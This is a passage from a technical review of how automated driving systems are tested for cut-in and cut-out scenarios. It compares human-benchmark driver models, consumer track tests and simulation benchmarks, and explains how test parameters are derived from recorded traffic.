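where ρ is the ego vehicle's reaction time, a its strongest acceleration, b the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and b_front the hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. The formula covers a worst case in which the ego vehicle accelerates throughout its reaction time while the vehicle ahead is already braking as hard as it can. A similar formula sets a minimum sideways distance.

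The situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. If another car moves sideways into the danger zone, the ego vehicle must first stop any sideways movement towards that car. If that is not enough, it must brake at b or harder.

Mattas and colleagues turned these rules into a simulated driver, using a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s² for both vehicles. With these values, a car at 120 km/h behind one at 80 km/h needs a gap of 90 m. Like the Fuzzy Safety Model, RSS is designed to anticipate danger, but it responds either fully or not at all.

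In the simulations, when the gap was short and the other car moved across slowly, the ego vehicle would have passed safely if it had kept its speed, but RSS made it brake and the cars collided. The lateral check in the Fuzzy Safety Model prevents this mistake. However, RSS avoided some collisions that the Fuzzy Safety Model did not, because RSS braked harder from the start.

A safety standard can use a human benchmark, under which some crashes are nobody's failure, or it can use RSS to determine whether the automated vehicle broke a rule. But the RSS result also depends on assumptions about how hard other vehicles brake. In a few of the simulations at very high speed, the RSS driver crashed when the lead vehicle braked much harder than assumed.

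### Everyday motorway traffic

Mattas and colleagues tested both performance models, the regulation's cut-in formula, and RSS on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They selected the 99 most severe cut-ins, in which the TTC fell to 5 seconds or less. No crash occurs in the recordings, so a good benchmark should class all 99 as preventable.

They also looked for needless braking in 243,897 pairs of vehicles driving in neighbouring lanes, one always ahead of the other. Neither vehicle ever left its lane, so they counted any braking by a model as a false alarm.

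| | Severe cut-ins wrongly classed as unpreventable (of 99) | Pairs with needless braking (of 243,897) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | 14 | 0 |
| Performance model 1 | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins that performance model 1 and the cut-in formula classed as unpreventable, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s² because they had anticipated the lane change. In three examples that Mattas and colleagues show, the driver began to slow a few seconds before the other car reached the lane marking. A benchmark that leaves out anticipation therefore classes collisions as unpreventable even when ordinary drivers can easily prevent them.

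The 15,782 false alarms are 6.5 per cent of the pairs, but most of the braking was mild. The real drivers also slowed at some point in 78 per cent of the pairs, although often for other reasons, such as traffic further ahead. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked hard less often than the real drivers. RSS braked much less often but much harder, and in one case cut the speed by 25 m/s (90 km/h). Mattas and colleagues argue that careful drivers brake early and mildly. The regulators added the Fuzzy Safety Model to the regulation.

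Two differences between the study and the regulation make the comparison less exact. The study used 3 m/s² for comfortable braking, while the regulation now uses 4 m/s². With the higher value, the proactive score starts to rise at a shorter gap, so the regulation's version should brake unnecessarily in fewer cases. The study's version of performance model 1 also waits until the other car has moved 0.72 m beyond the wandering zone, whatever its sideways speed, while the 2023 regulation allows 0.4 seconds. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, the study's version reacts 0.32 seconds later, which may account for some of its nine errors. Mattas and colleagues, who also proposed the Fuzzy Safety Model, acknowledge that their sample is small for a study of crash risk.

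### Near-crashes on American roads

Drivers in everyday traffic rarely come close to the point where the regulation is supposed to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, therefore tested the two models on recordings of cut-ins that nearly ended in crashes. The recordings came from SHRP2, an American study that fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers.

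A search of the data produced 685 cut-ins, all but three of them near-crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 and kept 51, and Olleja and colleagues could reconstruct 38 of these in enough detail. They recovered the other car's path by marking its position in the video by hand. Then, for each model, they removed the human driver's braking and kept the ego vehicle at constant speed unless the model braked. The other car always followed its original path.

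With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. The models changed the outcome as follows:

| | Human drivers | Performance model 1 | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Events in which the model braked later than the human | – | 27 of 34 | 10 of 38 |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

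Performance model 1 did not brake in four events, none of which ended in a crash. In three of them the other car accelerated away, so the TTC never fell below 2 seconds after the reaction time. In the fourth, the ego vehicle was already passing when the model detected the cut-in.

In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly. Performance model 1 waits until the other car reaches a fixed position and then for a fixed time, so it cannot respond faster to a more urgent lane change. The three crashes are 13 per cent of the 24 events in which doing nothing would have led to a collision. With so few events, this percentage is very uncertain, but the cause of the failures is clear from how the model works.

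The Fuzzy Safety Model braked more than 2 seconds before the human in five events. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues concluded that performance model 1 is neither competent nor careful, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model may be too careful.

### Were the human drivers a fair comparison?

The comparison depends on who these drivers were. Olleja and colleagues list several ways in which their sample may differ from ordinary drivers:

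| Feature of the sample | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| 66% of the drivers were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed US drivers | Less experienced drivers |
| Mostly events with harsh braking or swerving | Leaves out drivers who slowed early, but also drivers who never noticed the danger |
| No events in which distraction contributed | More attentive drivers |
| No crashes | Safer drivers, but only three of the 685 events were crashes |
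| No events that looked harmless on video | Riskier drivers |

Olleja and colleagues believe that the drivers in the sample were about average or somewhat less safe. If so, a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than they did, which makes the late braking of performance model 1 harder to defend. It also makes the early braking of the Fuzzy Safety Model look less excessive, although Olleja and colleagues argue that a good driver would brake in clear response to the cut-in, not to a slight drift. The sample leaves out drivers who steered away, so it cannot show how much the models' performance suffers because they only brake.

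Olleja and colleagues also argue that everyday driving data alone cannot validate a benchmark for emergencies. Suppose another car drifts slightly within its lane, straightens, and swerves across a second or two later. A driver model that brakes for the drift is further back when the swerve begins, so it avoids the crash. A careful human would have no reason to brake for the drift and might not be able to avoid the crash. If so, the model would wrongly class the collision as preventable by a human, and the error would not show up in data without crashes or near-crashes.

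Olleja's thesis supports the argument with a different experiment, which simulated rear-end crashes based on ordinary driving in highD. In these simulations, the following driver did not respond when the car ahead braked. The resulting crashes were less severe and less critical than real crashes from a German accident database. Simulated crashes based on SHRP2 near-crashes were about as critical as the real ones, but still less severe.

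Near-crash data have the opposite limitation, since they cannot show how often a model brakes unnecessarily. The 243,897 harmless pairs provide that information. Validation therefore needs both kinds of data, and Olleja recommends a range from everyday driving to severe crashes.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, performance model 1 crashes where real drivers did not, while the Fuzzy Safety Model avoids every crash but also reacts to small movements. They differ on whether braking gently for a car that never changes lanes is good defensive driving or a mistake.

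### What might replace the current models?

The journal version of the near-crash study, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), recommends adding a measure of urgency to both models. One possible measure is the time until the other car reaches the ego vehicle's path. Performance model 1 could then react faster to a quick swerve, and the Fuzzy Safety Model could respond later when a possible conflict is still several seconds away.

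Olleja's thesis describes a new detection method that counts a lane change as started when the other car reaches a sideways speed of 0.15 m/s, or when it is moving towards the lane marking and is within 5 cm of it. In the worked example, performance model 1 would no longer lose the 0.375 seconds the other car takes to cross the wandering zone. The model could then avoid a collision from a starting gap of about 24 m instead of 28 m, so it could handle the 27 m cut-in. But the method produces some false alarms, because cars drift sideways faster than 0.17 m/s in about a tenth of normal driving.

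Waymo researchers have proposed a model called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. The modelled driver responds when events contradict their expectations, so the response time depends on how the situation develops. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering NIEON for future benchmarks.

Another approach is to compare systems with a range of human behaviour instead of a single driver, which can reveal excessive caution that a pass or fail result does not show. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware in simulated cut-ins and graded its behaviour on five levels, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. The grades depended heavily on the measure used. Of the 108 runs, 98 were ultra-conservative by smallest TTC, but only 20 were by smallest gap, which placed 36 runs in the normal grade.

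*Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes (2025)* puts the Fuzzy Safety Model to a new use by reversing the roles. A car with driver assistance changes lanes in live traffic, and the model simulates an attentive driver behind it. The study also measures how hard the real driver behind had to brake, which provides a check on the model.

### What happens if the benchmark is wrong?

If the benchmark is too lax, an authority can approve a system that crashes where a careful human would not. In three of the American near-crashes, performance model 1 would have classed a collision as unpreventable, although the volunteers avoided one. If a manufacturer's system hit the other car in the same situation, the manufacturer could cite this result in its defence. The general duty to avoid preventable collisions would offer little protection, because the same model would determine which collisions count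 as preventable.

If the benchmark is too strict, systems must prevent collisions that no careful human could. This goes beyond the standard that the regulation describes, though it may be a reasonable aim for a machine. Such a benchmark could delay a system that would already be safer than human drivers. It could also encourage manufacturers to make their systems brake at every slight drift by a nearby car, which would annoy passengers and surprise the drivers behind.

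A strict benchmark does not always have this effect, because the system only has to match the simulated driver's outcome. In the worked example, a system that waits until the other car's tyre has crossed into the lane can still avoid the collision if it reacts within 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². But faster reactions cannot always make up for very early braking by the simulated driver. Two seconds of braking at 4 m/s² slow the ego vehicle by 29 km/h, so a system that ignored the first drift would face the same cut-in with a closing speed up to that much higher.

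The regulation offers both models as guidance, and each authority decides how to classify the difficulty of its tests. One authority could therefore treat the 27 m cut-in as unavoidable while another treats it as difficult but preventable. Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a lenient choice in one country can affect roads in the others.

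## Does passing one kind of scenario predict passing another?

Passing one kind of scenario is only weak evidence that a system will pass another. Every scenario tests braking, but in each one the system has to work out something different before it brakes.

| | Cut-in | Stationary target | Cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown at the start | Whether the other car will change lanes | Whether a distant object is real and in the lane | Whether the lead vehicle hides anything |
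| What the system must detect | Small sideways movements of a nearby vehicle | A motionless object, often more than 100 m away | The first visible part of an obstacle |
| What it must predict | The other driver's path | Very little | Whether the lead vehicle is leaving the lane |
| Earlier choice that matters most | Speed relative to the next lane | Speed relative to detection range | Following distance |
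| Typical failure | Braking too late, or too hard for a harmless lane change | Treating the obstacle as roadside clutter | Following too closely, or accelerating towards the obstacle |

A system that stops for a car exposed 75 m ahead by a cut-out should usually also stop for the same car in plain view at the same speed, because it has at least as much time. Passing the plain-view test does not predict passing the cut-out test, since a system with excellent detection can still follow too closely to stop. Passing cut-in tests is weak evidence that a system will stop for stationary cars, because many systems respond readily to moving vehicles but discount stationary ones, as Ford's BlueCruise did at high speed.

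### Four driver models in three scenarios

The most direct comparison comes from de Gelder and Op den Camp, who ran the four driver models from their cut-out simulations through cut-ins and lead-vehicle decelerations as well. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in the highD recordings as the ego vehicle once, and then kept only some of the events:

| | Events found | Events kept | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
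| Cut-in | 2,992 | 362 | Intruder's speed below 95% of the ego vehicle's, and a headway under 2 s |
| Cut-out | 3,069 | 819 | A vehicle further ahead that is slower than the ego vehicle |
| Lead-vehicle deceleration | 20,351 | 482 | Braking harder than 2 m/s² |

As with the cut-outs, they ran every event at ten headways from 2 seconds down to 0.2. The models collided as follows:

| | Cut-in (3,620 runs) | Cut-out (8,190 runs) | Deceleration (4,820 runs) |
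|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | 349 (9.6%) | 195 (2.4%) | 2,202 (45.7%) |
| Performance model 1 | 538 (14.9%) | 65 (0.8%) | 1,303 (27.0%) |
| RSS | 266 (7.3%) | 21 (0.3%) | 6 (0.1%) |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 (10.7%) | 23 (0.3%) | 15 (0.3%) |

RSS had the fewest collisions in all three scenarios. The order of the other models in cut-outs correctly predicted their order in decelerations, but not in cut-ins. The cut-in formula had the most collisions in cut-outs and decelerations but the second fewest in cut-ins, where performance model 1 had the most.

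The size of the differences between models' collision rates changed even more from one scenario to another. Performance model 1 collided 1.4 times as often as the Fuzzy Safety Model in cut-ins, 2.8 times as often in cut-outs and 87 times as often in decelerations.

The models differ so sharply in deceleration scenarios because two of them respond only when the TTC is low. When the lead vehicle starts to brake, both vehicles are travelling at about the same speed, so the TTC is still very long. The Fuzzy Safety Model assumes that the lead vehicle might brake at any moment. At 100 km/h, with the regulation's values, it brakes gently behind a vehicle at the same speed if the gap is below about 66 m. Even the longest simulated headway gives a gap of only 56 m, so the model brakes before the lead vehicle has slowed.

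In this study, performance model 1 responded only to time to collision and had 1,303 collisions. The regulation's version responds when the lead vehicle brakes harder than 5 m/s², so it would probably have fewer.

Anticipation helps less in a cut-in, partly because the other car can hit the ego vehicle from the side. TTC always falls below 1 second before a collision with the rear of another car, but the study did not calculate TTC for a car that was never in front. The Fuzzy Safety Model collided in 387 cut-in runs, but its TTC fell to 1 second or less in only 205, so at least 182 of its collisions (47 per cent) must have been side impacts. For RSS, at least 109 of 266 collisions must have been side impacts.

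The cut-in formula probably did better than performance model 1 in cut-ins because it reacts faster. If the intruder arrives so close that both models respond at once, the shorter delay matters most. In a cut-out the TTC usually falls more gradually, and performance model 1 gains time by responding at a TTC of 2 seconds rather than at a lower value.

De Gelder and Op den Camp also counted near misses, using two definitions: a TTC of 1 second or less, and a Brake Threat Number of 0.8 or more. The Brake Threat Number measures how difficult it is to avoid a collision by braking. It is 0 when there is no threat and above 1 when braking can no longer prevent a collision. On both measures and in every scenario, RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model did best, performance model 1 came third and the cut-in formula came last. The models' ranking in one scenario therefore predicted their ranking in another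 much better for near misses than for collisions.

These counts are better for comparing models within a scenario than for deciding which scenario is hardest. Every model faced the same events at the same headways within a scenario, but the study selected events differently for each scenario. It kept only the hardest-braking 2 per cent of decelerations but 27 per cent of cut-outs, and the cars exposed by the cut-outs were slower but still moving. It also simulated a headway of 0.2 seconds as often as one of 2 seconds, which doesn't reflect how people drive. The cut-in formula's 46 per cent collision rate in decelerations therefore isn't evidence that decelerations are more dangerous than cut-outs on real roads.

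### How much detail each scenario needs

A test scenario reduces a real event to a few numbers, and the numbers that matter differ between scenarios. To measure how well each simplified form reproduced the recorded events, de Gelder and Op den Camp used the F1 score, which combines two measures:

recall = failures that occur in both forms / all failures with the recorded movements

precision = failures that occur in both forms / all failures in the simplified form

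F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

Suppose a model fails 100 events as recorded and 80 in simplified form, with 60 events in both groups. Recall is 60 per cent (60 of 100), precision is 75 per cent (60 of 80), and F1 is 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. F1 is low if either measure is low, so a simplified form cannot score well just by making the model fail every event.

The version of the cut-in closest to the regulation's gives the intruder constant forward and sideways speeds. Adding the intruder's average acceleration or braking improved the match. Leaving out the sideways speed, so that the intruder changed lanes instantly, generally made the match much worse, because the ego vehicle had less time to react and failed tests it would have passed with the recorded movements.

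In cut-outs, lane-change duration made almost no difference once the simplified form included the acceleration of both vehicles ahead. That acceleration mattered most for the cut-in formula and performance model 1, where even small speed changes could turn a pass into a fail. Because there were so few collisions in cut-outs, each mismatch also affected the score more.

The regulation's form describes a deceleration by its starting speed, final speed and average deceleration. In most comparisons, this form missed many of the failures that occurred with the recorded braking, possibly because an average does not show a short period of harder braking. The cut-in formula failed all but one of the 4,820 runs, which is the only reason it scored perfectly on both near-miss measures.

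De Gelder and Op den Camp also tried a statistical method that describes each recorded movement as a mixture of a few typical shapes. Four or five shapes generally gave the best match for cut-ins, and five did for decelerations. With RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model, even five shapes were too few for cut-outs. So a set of numbers that represents cut-ins well may be inadequate for cut-outs, which makes it harder to compare a system's results across the two.

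Each extra parameter adds detail but makes it harder to estimate how often a combination occurs and to cover the full range with tests. De Gelder and Op den Camp therefore recommend that UN Regulation No. 157 require a justification for the chosen parameters instead of prescribing a longer list. They add that testers concerned only with safety could look at recall alone, although a safe system might then fail some tests unfairly.

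### One car on a test track

Driver models have perfect information about the vehicles around them, so their results leave out differences in detection. *Consumer Safety Confidence Framework*, by Leggett and Calcroft, describes a trial that included these differences. The insurance industry's Thatcham Research led the trial, and Zenzic, a British organisation that promotes self-driving vehicles, published it. No car with an automated lane keeping system was publicly available, so the team instead used a 2021 Toyota C-HR with driver assistance and radar-controlled braking.

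In the cut-out tests, the Toyota followed another car at 60 km/h with a headway of 1.8 to 1.9 seconds until that car moved aside and exposed a stationary target. The Toyota avoided the target at two independent test sites, but it had to brake harder than 5 m/s². Thatcham's preliminary runs had suggested that the harder setting was the car's limit. Later runs contradicted this, which shows that results from a few attempts can be unreliable.

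The Toyota did worse in cut-ins, where it again drove at 60 km/h and a slower target on a robotic platform moved into its lane. In the harder cut-ins its braking was often unreliable, and the test driver had to intervene. It was much more reliable in the easier ones, where the closing speed was 10 or 20 km/h and gentle braking was usually enough.

Leggett and Calcroft attribute the difference to what the sensors could detect. Assistance systems often look for the front or rear of a vehicle, but a car cutting in mainly shows its side. The test car's radar also had to pick out the sideways movement of one vehicle among several objects.

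The target may have contributed to the failures. Its manufacturer had certification that its front and rear, but not its side, reflected radar like a small car. A real car might have been easier to detect. On the other hand, the platform had difficulty moving sideways faster than 1.5 m/s, so the trial largely left out the most abrupt cut-ins.

Simulation also predicted cut-outs better than cut-ins. In cut-outs, the virtual Toyota avoided the target, as the real one had. The match was mainly in the outcome, because the virtual car braked at up to about 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can achieve. In the harder cut-ins, the virtual car braked gently and generally avoided a collision, whereas the real car often did not respond. The simulated radar detected the other vehicle under ideal conditions, which probably explains much of the difference. A manufacturer that has checked its simulation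 against cut-outs still has to check it against cut-ins.

### What consumer tests reveal

Safety ratings are less useful for this question because they usually combine scenarios. Euro NCAP (2024) grades assisted driving on Assistance Competence, which covers how the system helps the driver and keeps the driver engaged, and Safety Backup, which covers how it acts to avoid a collision in critical situations. Tesla's Model S did well in Safety Backup but poorly in Assistance Competence, according to Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*. The two grades can therefore differ, but neither separates cut-ins from cut-outs.

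In AAA's track tests, five cars with driver assistance hit a disabled vehicle in 66 per cent of attempts, according to FOX 26 Houston's *AAA reports relying on active driving assistance puts drivers at risk*. AAA's spokesman singled out this scenario as particularly difficult for all the cars.

In 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi ran a much larger test in China. It tested driver assistance in 36 cars on a closed motorway, mostly with other vehicles driving nearby. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes the six scenarios. The results in the table come from Thompson's *Massive safety test of Chinese vehicles examined 36 cars* (2025).

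| Scenario | Cars that passed |
|---|---|
| Lead car swerves away and exposes a stopped car | 14% |
| Road works block the lane | Seven named |
| Lorry partly blocks the lane at road works, at night | 47% |
| Unlit car stands across two lanes, at night | 27% |
| Car from a slip road cuts across several lanes | A small number |
| Boar runs across the road | One |

The cars passed 44 of 183 motorway runs (24 per cent), according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). In nine city scenarios, 26 cars passed 103 of 233 runs (44 per cent). Not all 36 cars ran all six motorway scenarios, because damage kept some out of later tests and Dongchedi entered only the best car of each brand in some of the harder ones. The pass rate for the forced merge therefore comes from a stronger group of cars than the rate for the cut-out.

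Thompson names five cars that passed the cut-out and seven that passed the road works. Only the Tesla Model 3 is on both lists. If the lists are complete and all 36 cars drove both tests, about one car would be on both lists by chance if the results were unrelated (5 × 7 / 36). So in this test, a car that stopped for a suddenly exposed vehicle was apparently no more likely than the others to handle a blocked lane.

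Each car had only one attempt, however, and random variation can hide a real connection. If a car passes a scenario in half of its attempts, two identical cars will get different results half the time. For example, the Tesla Model X and Model 3 each passed five of the six scenarios, but the Model X drove into the road works and the Model 3 failed to slow enough for the boar. According to Electrek, both had the same system, though perhaps different software versions. Aito's M9 failed the test with the lorry, while its cheaper M7 passed.

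The results caused a dispute about the method. Most of the criticism reported in the press came from bloggers and other commentators:

| Objection | Reply or assessment |
|---|---|
| Speeds and following distances varied between cars | Dongchedi said that it tested all the cars under standardised conditions |
| Testers interfered with some runs or blocked sensors | These were allegations, and critics also complained of poor transparency |
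| One attempt per scenario is too few | Dongchedi said that the results applied only to these scenarios and did not measure overall ability |
| The situations were too extreme | Defenders said that such tests expose weaknesses that marketing hides |
| Speeds exceeded 120 km/h, the limit up to which carmakers in China claim that emergency braking works | Such speeds are legal there, according to Thompson |

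The objection about following distance matters most for the cut-out. A short gap was a fair part of the test if the assistance system set it, but if the testers did, the result partly reflects their choice. Dongchedi's driver often remarked that the cars seemed to be following far too closely, and Electrek also saw many of them swerve before they braked. A car that swerves towards occupied lanes and then returns has less road left to stop.

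Manufacturers generally responded cautiously. Luo (2025), in *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response*, reports that the Huawei-backed alliance HIMA acknowledged the test but declined to comment. Elon Musk promoted Tesla's results, while Tesla's vice-president in China said rankings were not the focus. An executive of GAC Toyota pointed out that one of its cars had passed seven of the nine city scenarios. An executive of Voyah, which did not take part, said the test had exposed a shared difficulty in recognising unusual obstacles and called for mandatory national standards.

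Dongchedi said it had wanted to educate the public about the limits of driver assistance, not to rank brands. On 24 July it also complained that people were misusing the videos to spread false claims, according to KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests*.

The China Automotive Engineering Research Institute later tested more than 40 models in more than 30 city situations and over 20 motorway and other traffic situations, including disappearing lead cars and forced cut-ins. It concluded that Chinese driver assistance had improved significantly overall, according to GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025). An overall improvement does not show whether the same cars handled both the cut-ins and the disappearing lead cars.

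### Learned driving models in simulation

Simulation benchmarks can repeat the same scenarios for many driving models, including neural networks that learn to drive from examples. Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark, has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 scenario types. It runs in a closed loop, so the model's actions affect what happens next.

The main result is the driving score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) defines it as the percentage of each route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation and averaged over all routes. Hitting a vehicle multiplies that route's score by 0.6, so one such collision in five otherwise perfect routes gives an average of 92. Under one version of the rules, driving too slowly also multiplies the score by 0.7, so a cautious system can lose points without hitting anything.

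*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) reports separate scores for five models that received the exact positions of all vehicles. PLUTO and Diffusion Planner worked from coordinates, BEV-RGB and BEV-Mask from top-down images, and InstructDriver from a text description.

| | PLUTO | Diffusion Planner | BEV-RGB | InstructDriver | BEV-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway cut-in | 100.0 | 74.4 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 62.8 |
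| Parking cut-in | 79.8 | 80.0 | 52.5 | 68.0 | 15.0 |
| Static cut-in | 92.0 | 74.6 | 46.5 | 87.2 | 33.2 |
| Parked obstacle | 100.0 | 84.0 | 50.4 | 24.0 | 59.9 |
| Accident ahead | 63.2 | 61.5 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| Hard braking ahead | 63.2 | 32.0 | 70.5 | 74.8 | 49.5 |

InstructDriver scored 93.4 in highway cut-ins but 24.0 with parked obstacles. Across the five models, the correlation between these two scores is close to zero (−0.06). Scores also varied between kinds of cut-in. BEV-RGB had a perfect score in highway cut-ins but less than half that in static cut-ins. Detection cannot explain these differences, because all the models had the positions of the other vehicles.

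With only five models and five routes per score, chance could explain part of the pattern. The controller also cut the throttle above 5 m/s (18 km/h), so even the highway cut-ins took place at low speed and are little evidence of how well the models would stop from motorway speeds.

Parked obstacles also require more than braking, because the model has to drive round them to finish the route. A low score can therefore mean that the car stopped safely and stayed there. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) gives examples for a camera-based model called UniAD-Tiny, with one run per route:

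| | Route completed | Collisions | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static cut-in | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Parking cut-in | 25% | 0 | 25 |
| Parked obstacle | 36% | 1 | 21 |

In the parking cut-in, the model didn't collide with anything but lost three-quarters of the points because it remained blocked. A different method of initial training let it pass the parked obstacle and finish that route, but it still got stuck in the parking cut-in, after 67 per cent of the route. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model keeps driving as well as whether it can stop, while the United Nations track test for a stationary target mainly tests stopping.

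Bench2Drive also groups its scenarios into five skills, which *BLUE* (2026) lists as merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. These groups do not match the scenario classes used for motorway approval. Bench2Drive puts highway cut-ins under merging, but parking and static cut-ins under emergency braking. It puts parked obstacles under overtaking.

The skill scores still show that systems with similar averages can have different weaknesses. PLUTO and the camera-based DriveTransformer both completed 35.91 per cent of all routes successfully, and their averages across the five skills were almost equal. But PLUTO succeeded in 44 per cent of overtaking routes, compared with 30 per cent for DriveTransformer. In emergency braking, the skill that matters most for an obstacle ahead, PLUTO succeeded in 28 per cent of routes and DriveTransformer in 49 per cent.

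Newer systems score far higher overall. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports a driving score of 97.71 on Bench2Drive for software that works on top of an existing driving model, AutoMoT. A system could still have an average this high while failing one scenario type completely, since perfect scores in 43 types and zero in the remaining one would average 97.73.

High scores also do not carry over fully to other situations. Without the added software, AutoMoT scored 97.63 on one set of held-out routes, 87.16 on held-out routes from a later version of the benchmark, and 79.46 on those from Fail2Drive, a separate benchmark that includes rare and difficult situations. The added software raised the last two scores to 98.43 and 91.75.

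## Where do the test parameters come from?

The numbers in a test scenario come partly from recordings of real traffic and partly from engineering judgement. Researchers search the recordings for cut-ins and cut-outs, measure the speeds and gaps, and estimate how often each combination occurs. They then have to decide how rare a cut-in must be before a manufacturer may ignore it, and which of the remaining combinations are worth testing.

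### Finding cut-ins and cut-outs in recorded traffic

A traffic recording usually consists of positions and speeds measured several times a second, with nothing to mark where a cut-in begins. Software therefore tags each vehicle's activities, such as "changing lane", "leading vehicle" or "decelerating", with start and end times, then searches for combinations of tags. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, counted a cut-in when a vehicle became the leading vehicle while changing lanes. For lead-vehicle deceleration, they looked for a vehicle tagged "leading vehicle" and "decelerating" at the same time.

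A search for cut-outs reverses the first pattern and looks for a leading vehicle that moves out of the lane. It must also require a slower vehicle further ahead, or most of the results will be harmless.

The search conditions affect the resulting numbers. The Japanese carmakers' association, JAMA, accepts a cut-in only if the other vehicle is slower than the ego vehicle, is within 100 m and changes lanes in one continuous movement. This excludes a driver who hesitates partway through the lane change. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) also accepts faster vehicles, which makes the average cut-in look safer even though the traffic may be the same.

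The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. JAMA measures it at the start of the manoeuvre, while Feng and colleagues measured it when the other vehicle crossed the lane marking. If the ego vehicle is closing at 10 m/s and the other car takes 0.8 seconds to reach the marking, a gap of 30 m at the start of the manoeuvre shrinks to 22 m at the marking. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) starts the scenario a few seconds before the lane change, which gives the tested system a chance to respond to early signs of it.

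### What each kind of recording misses

| Source | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video | Shows every vehicle, including those hidden from the driver behind | Covers a short stretch of road |
| Fixed roadside cameras | Can record the same place for a long time | Show little of what happened before or after |
| Instrumented private cars | Record whole trips, including near-crashes | See only what the car's own sensors can see |
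| Test or company fleets | Can record with high-quality sensors | The fleet's driving style may change how others behave |
| Police crash records | Cover the most severe events | Contain no continuous speeds or positions |

If a drone films 400 m of motorway, a car travelling at 120 km/h is in view for only 12 seconds. When de Gelder and Op den Camp used the highD drone recordings, they also dropped the last 100 m of each ego vehicle's path, because vehicles ahead would otherwise have left the picture in the middle of a scenario. At 120 km/h, that would leave 9 seconds.

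The SHRP2 study recorded complete trips by volunteers at six American locations between 2010 and 2013. Software flagged harsh braking, swerves and activations of safety systems, and reviewers checked the video. According to Ali and colleagues, this identified about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes in 34.5 million miles of driving, or one near-crash every 4,900 miles. Cars equipped to record this kind of data are less useful for cut-outs, because their sensors often cannot measure the distance to an obstacle hidden by the lead vehicle.

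A company's fleet can also influence the behaviour it records. Vehicles left smaller gaps when cutting in ahead of Waymo's cars than ahead of human drivers, so parameter ranges based on one group may not suit the other.

Ali and colleagues propose that developers take the circumstances of a crash from police records and fill in the missing speeds and accelerations from ordinary driving in similar conditions. The weakness is that drivers who crashed may have been going faster, or braking later, than those who did not.

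### "Reasonably foreseeable" as a statistical limit

UN Regulation No. 157 forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, but it does not say how rare an event must be to count as unforeseeable. De Gelder and Op den Camp turn the phrase into a rate per hour of driving. They choose a range of parameter values such that

events per hour × share of events outside the range = ε

where ε is the highest acceptable rate of events outside the range. In their data, 297 cut-ins occurred in 63 hours, or 4.7 an hour. If ε is 0.1 an hour, about 2.1 per cent of cut-ins may fall outside the range, which is one every ten hours.

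An event that is rare for one car can be common across a fleet. With ε at 0.01 an hour, 10,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would together encounter 100 cut-ins a day outside the range. De Gelder and Op den Camp used 0.1 and 0.01 only as illustrations, and they say that a large deployment might need a much lower value. A lower value requires more data. They suggest roughly 1/ε hours of recordings, so a limit of one event in 10,000 hours requires about 10,000 hours.

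The choice of ε affects responsibility. JAMA's safety evaluation excludes collisions that are preventable but not foreseeable, although JAMA wants developers to collect such events and improve their systems. Waymo researchers have taken a broader view and also test scenarios that they never recorded but still consider foreseeable.

### From recorded events to ranges

Nakamura and colleagues published an early version of this approach in 2022. According to JAMA, they extracted cut-ins from recordings by fixed cameras and instrumented cars on Japanese motorways, estimated how often each combination of speeds and gap occurred, and kept those above a chosen frequency. *Cut-Out Scenario Generation With Reasonability Foreseeable Parameter Range From Real Highway Dataset* (Muslim, Endo and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to cut-outs, in which the newly exposed vehicle is sometimes slower than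 the one that left.

De Gelder and Op den Camp object that both studies assumed a Beta distribution with end points chosen in advance and treated the parameters as independent. JAMA's 2026 account differs on independence, since it combines closing speed and gap in one distribution. Such assumptions make the estimate more accurate if they are right, but can make the limits wrong if they are not, particularly for rare events.

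De Gelder and Op den Camp tried two ways to avoid such assumptions. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve over each recorded event and adds the curves together. For one parameter, the estimated density is

f(x) = 1 / (N × h) × sum of K((x − x_i) / h)

where N is the number of events, x_i is the value in event i, K is the bell curve and h is its width. A wide curve smooths out real detail, and a narrow one follows chance variation.

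Their other method uses only the most extreme tenth of the values. Extreme value theory shows that, under mild conditions, the excess z above a high enough threshold approximately follows a known family of curves:

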